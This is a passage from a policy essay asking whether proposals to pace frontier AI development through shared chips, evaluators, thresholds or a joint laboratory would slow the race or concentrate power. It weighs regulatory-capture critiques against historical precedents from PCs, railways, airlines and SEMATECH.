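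expected harm = how often the model misbehaves × the harm each time

Suppose a well-tested common stack halves the frequency of failures every year, but each year's more capable models do three times as much damage when they fail. Expected harm then rises by 50% a year, even though every test score improves. With separate stacks, one developer's mistake might not spread to the others' models.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

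Critics of the 2026 pacing proposals mostly suspected that the leading developers wanted rules that would keep others out. They were less worried about a common chip. Political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry gaining control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's claim that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation for their own benefit.

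Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes a post by David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, without an antitrust exemption or evaluators to police competitors that weren't at the frontier. Vice President JD Vance thought companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

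The economic argument that a shared standard would concentrate power is that an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this argument and cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. The board decided which airlines could fly between American states, and in 40 years it never approved a new major carrier. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, since evaluators that Anthropic accepts voluntarily become an advantage once the state imposes them on everyone else. The article uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a ban on principle and people who profit from it.

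The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute at its rate in the first half of 2026. As a rough comparison, the same contract would take a fifth of a $1 billion annual research budget. A smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators, but if the cost didn't fall with its size, the critics would be right about the burden.

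Anthropic's reply is that small companies would be exempt. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued more generally in 2024 that, without thresholds, rules would fall on every start-up and entrench the largest companies.

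In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large companies instead of particular models. They argue that a threshold based on a model's compute soon becomes outdated, and that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

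These exemptions answer the complaint about start-ups better than the complaint about challengers. A company with twenty employees would be exempt from Anthropic's framework. But a company trying to overtake Anthropic would have to spend well over $1 billion on research, and the rules would start to apply at about the time it became a serious rival. This is hard to avoid, because a serious rival's models may be just as dangerous as Anthropic's. An audit that costs such a company 1% or 2% of its budget is a tolerable price for safety. An agency that can refuse permission, as the Civil Aeronautics Board could, is a much greater danger to competition than an audit.

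Sacks's suggestion that the leaders slow down on their own has some merit, and Anthropic did later delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But Townhall itself says that Meta's open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so six weeks is about a third of that lead. A leader could slow down alone for a few weeks or months, but not for the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) reasonably distinguishes two kinds of request. Opening its own offices to evaluators requires Anthropic to spend money and give up some secrecy, which makes the promise credible, whereas limits imposed by the state also bind its competitors.

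Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence about regulatory capture than guesses about its motives. In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. It would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, responded that the draft left states a role in areas such as child protection and liability, and that the company would revise it. thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the federal standard offered in exchange was far too weak. A month later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only legal protection would be unlikely to volunteer the second point, but the essay does not bind Anthropic's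 lobbyists.

Other critics, including Representative Casar, think the pacing plans are too weak to stop dangerous AI. This criticism and the capture charge could both be true. thezvi doubts that a determined company would find it hard to satisfy required reports and tests on paper. Large companies could afford the paperwork but small ones might not, so a rule could burden newcomers without slowing the leaders.

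Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, sensibly points out that a danger can be real even if the person warning about it stands to profit. The harder objection comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which doubts that AI will become an uncontrollable superintelligence. If it is right, a drastic rule would concentrate power without providing any needed protection. This objection is much stronger against a single world laboratory than against an audit.

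### Remedies that other industries have tried

**Published designs.** IBM's manual let other companies build for the PC, and Compaq could replace the part that IBM kept private. For a security device, Aarne and Petrie point to open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose designs anyone can inspect. But publishing a design helps a rival only if the rival can manufacture it, and very few companies can make advanced chips. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on a flaw. Dual_EC_DRBG, one of the suspect encryption standards, was public, and researchers pointed out a possible back door in 2007, but the American standards agency didn't withdraw it until 2014.

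Publishing a whole training stack would also help everyone train better models, including developers outside the agreement. Fist and colleagues want AI companies to share more about what drives progress, but accept that some breakthroughs may be too sensitive to share. A government that wanted to slow the race would publish the design of the security device but not the training code.

**Second sources.** IBM demanded a second supplier for its PC's processor, so Intel licensed the design to AMD, but Intel stopped sharing its designs once it no longer needed to. It refused to share the 386, introduced in 1985, and AMD didn't begin selling its own version until 1991, in the middle of a long legal fight. By then Compaq and others were buying the 386 from Intel alone, and IBM was no longer important enough to insist on a second supplier. A government that mandated a chip could keep insisting on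 one if it made the licence a condition of the mandate and included future versions. A second factory making an identical chip would still reproduce every flaw in it, whereas AMD's later, independent designs weren't affected by Meltdown, a security flaw in Intel's chips.

Goble cites the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required railway charges to be "reasonable and just" and banned discriminatory rates. A chip supplier could likewise have to publish its prices and serve customers in the order they applied. But such rules depend heavily on the regulator. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the new railway commission couldn't set rates, and Congress didn't give it that power until 1906. After 1935 the same commission regulated long-distance trucking in ways that protected existing companies from new ones.

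**Separating suppliers from competitors.** Railways that owned coal mines had a reason to charge other mines more for transport, so in 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares, which removed much of the rule's effect. A similar rule for AI would bar the supplier of a mandated chip from training frontier models, and would have to cover shareholdings from the start. Applying it to Google would break up a company that designs its chips and models together, which might raise costs for its customers.

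The same principle applies to evaluators. The American Conservative objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A regulator could avoid this objection by choosing the evaluators itself. Economists tested this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat by randomly assigning pollution auditors to factories and paying them from a common fund. These auditors reported more honestly than those hired by the factories, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment had a control group, which makes it stronger evidence than most of the precedents.

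**Expiry dates.** If the law that created the Civil Aeronautics Board had contained an expiry date, airlines would have had to defend the board's record every few years. Instead, the board lasted until Congress passed a law in 1978 that gradually removed its powers and closed it at the start of 1985. But expiry dates don't guarantee a serious review. Parts of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress kept renewing some of them until 2020. An expiring cap on AI could also release a great deal of stored-up compute at once, so a safer law would let the supplier's monopoly expire before the cap.

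According to the law firm Holland & Knight, American courts treat an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production as illegal, whatever its motive. If the restriction is part of a genuine collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. Developers would therefore face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each set its own pace of development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but the firm thinks it would only partly protect agreements on pace.

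SEMATECH operated under an earlier version of that law. Some smaller chip companies complained that its minimum fee of $1 million a year and its priorities suited large members, so a legal exemption can itself create a privileged group. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used another law, the Defense Production Act, to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment under official supervision. That supervision is a useful model, with officials in the meetings and records of what the companies agree. But the companies were trying to make more of something everyone wanted, so outsiders had little reason to object. An agreement to make less would need closer supervision, and probably a new law.

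### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Probable effect on the race | Probable effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| Open interface standard | Speeds it up by making parts cheaper | Spreads it among makers of the standardised part; strengthens makers of parts that stay closed |
| Mandated common chip | Speeds it up if the chip is cheap and keeps improving; slows it if the design is frozen and a cap limits numbers | Concentrates it in the supplier and whoever controls the supplier |
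| Mandated training software | Speeds it up by spreading improvements | Favours whoever maintains the software, less so if the code is open |
| Shared training facility | Slows it if the law fixes the budget and bans frontier training elsewhere | Concentrates it most of all |

The conclusion about interface standards has the best support, because the PC industry offers decades of data on prices, sales and investment, although better manufacturing explains much of the fall in prices. Intel's conduct and the experience of suppliers and organisers in motor racing also support the claim that a mandated supplier gains power. The estimate of how much a frozen chip design would slow AI rests only on arithmetic, since no government has tried freezing one and developers might compensate with better algorithms.

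SEMATECH supports the claim about duplicated spending, but the rest of the case for a shared facility relies on analogy. SEMATECH's members kept their own factories and continued to compete, whereas members of a joint AI laboratory would have to give up the activity that made them valuable before knowing whether the others would keep their promises.
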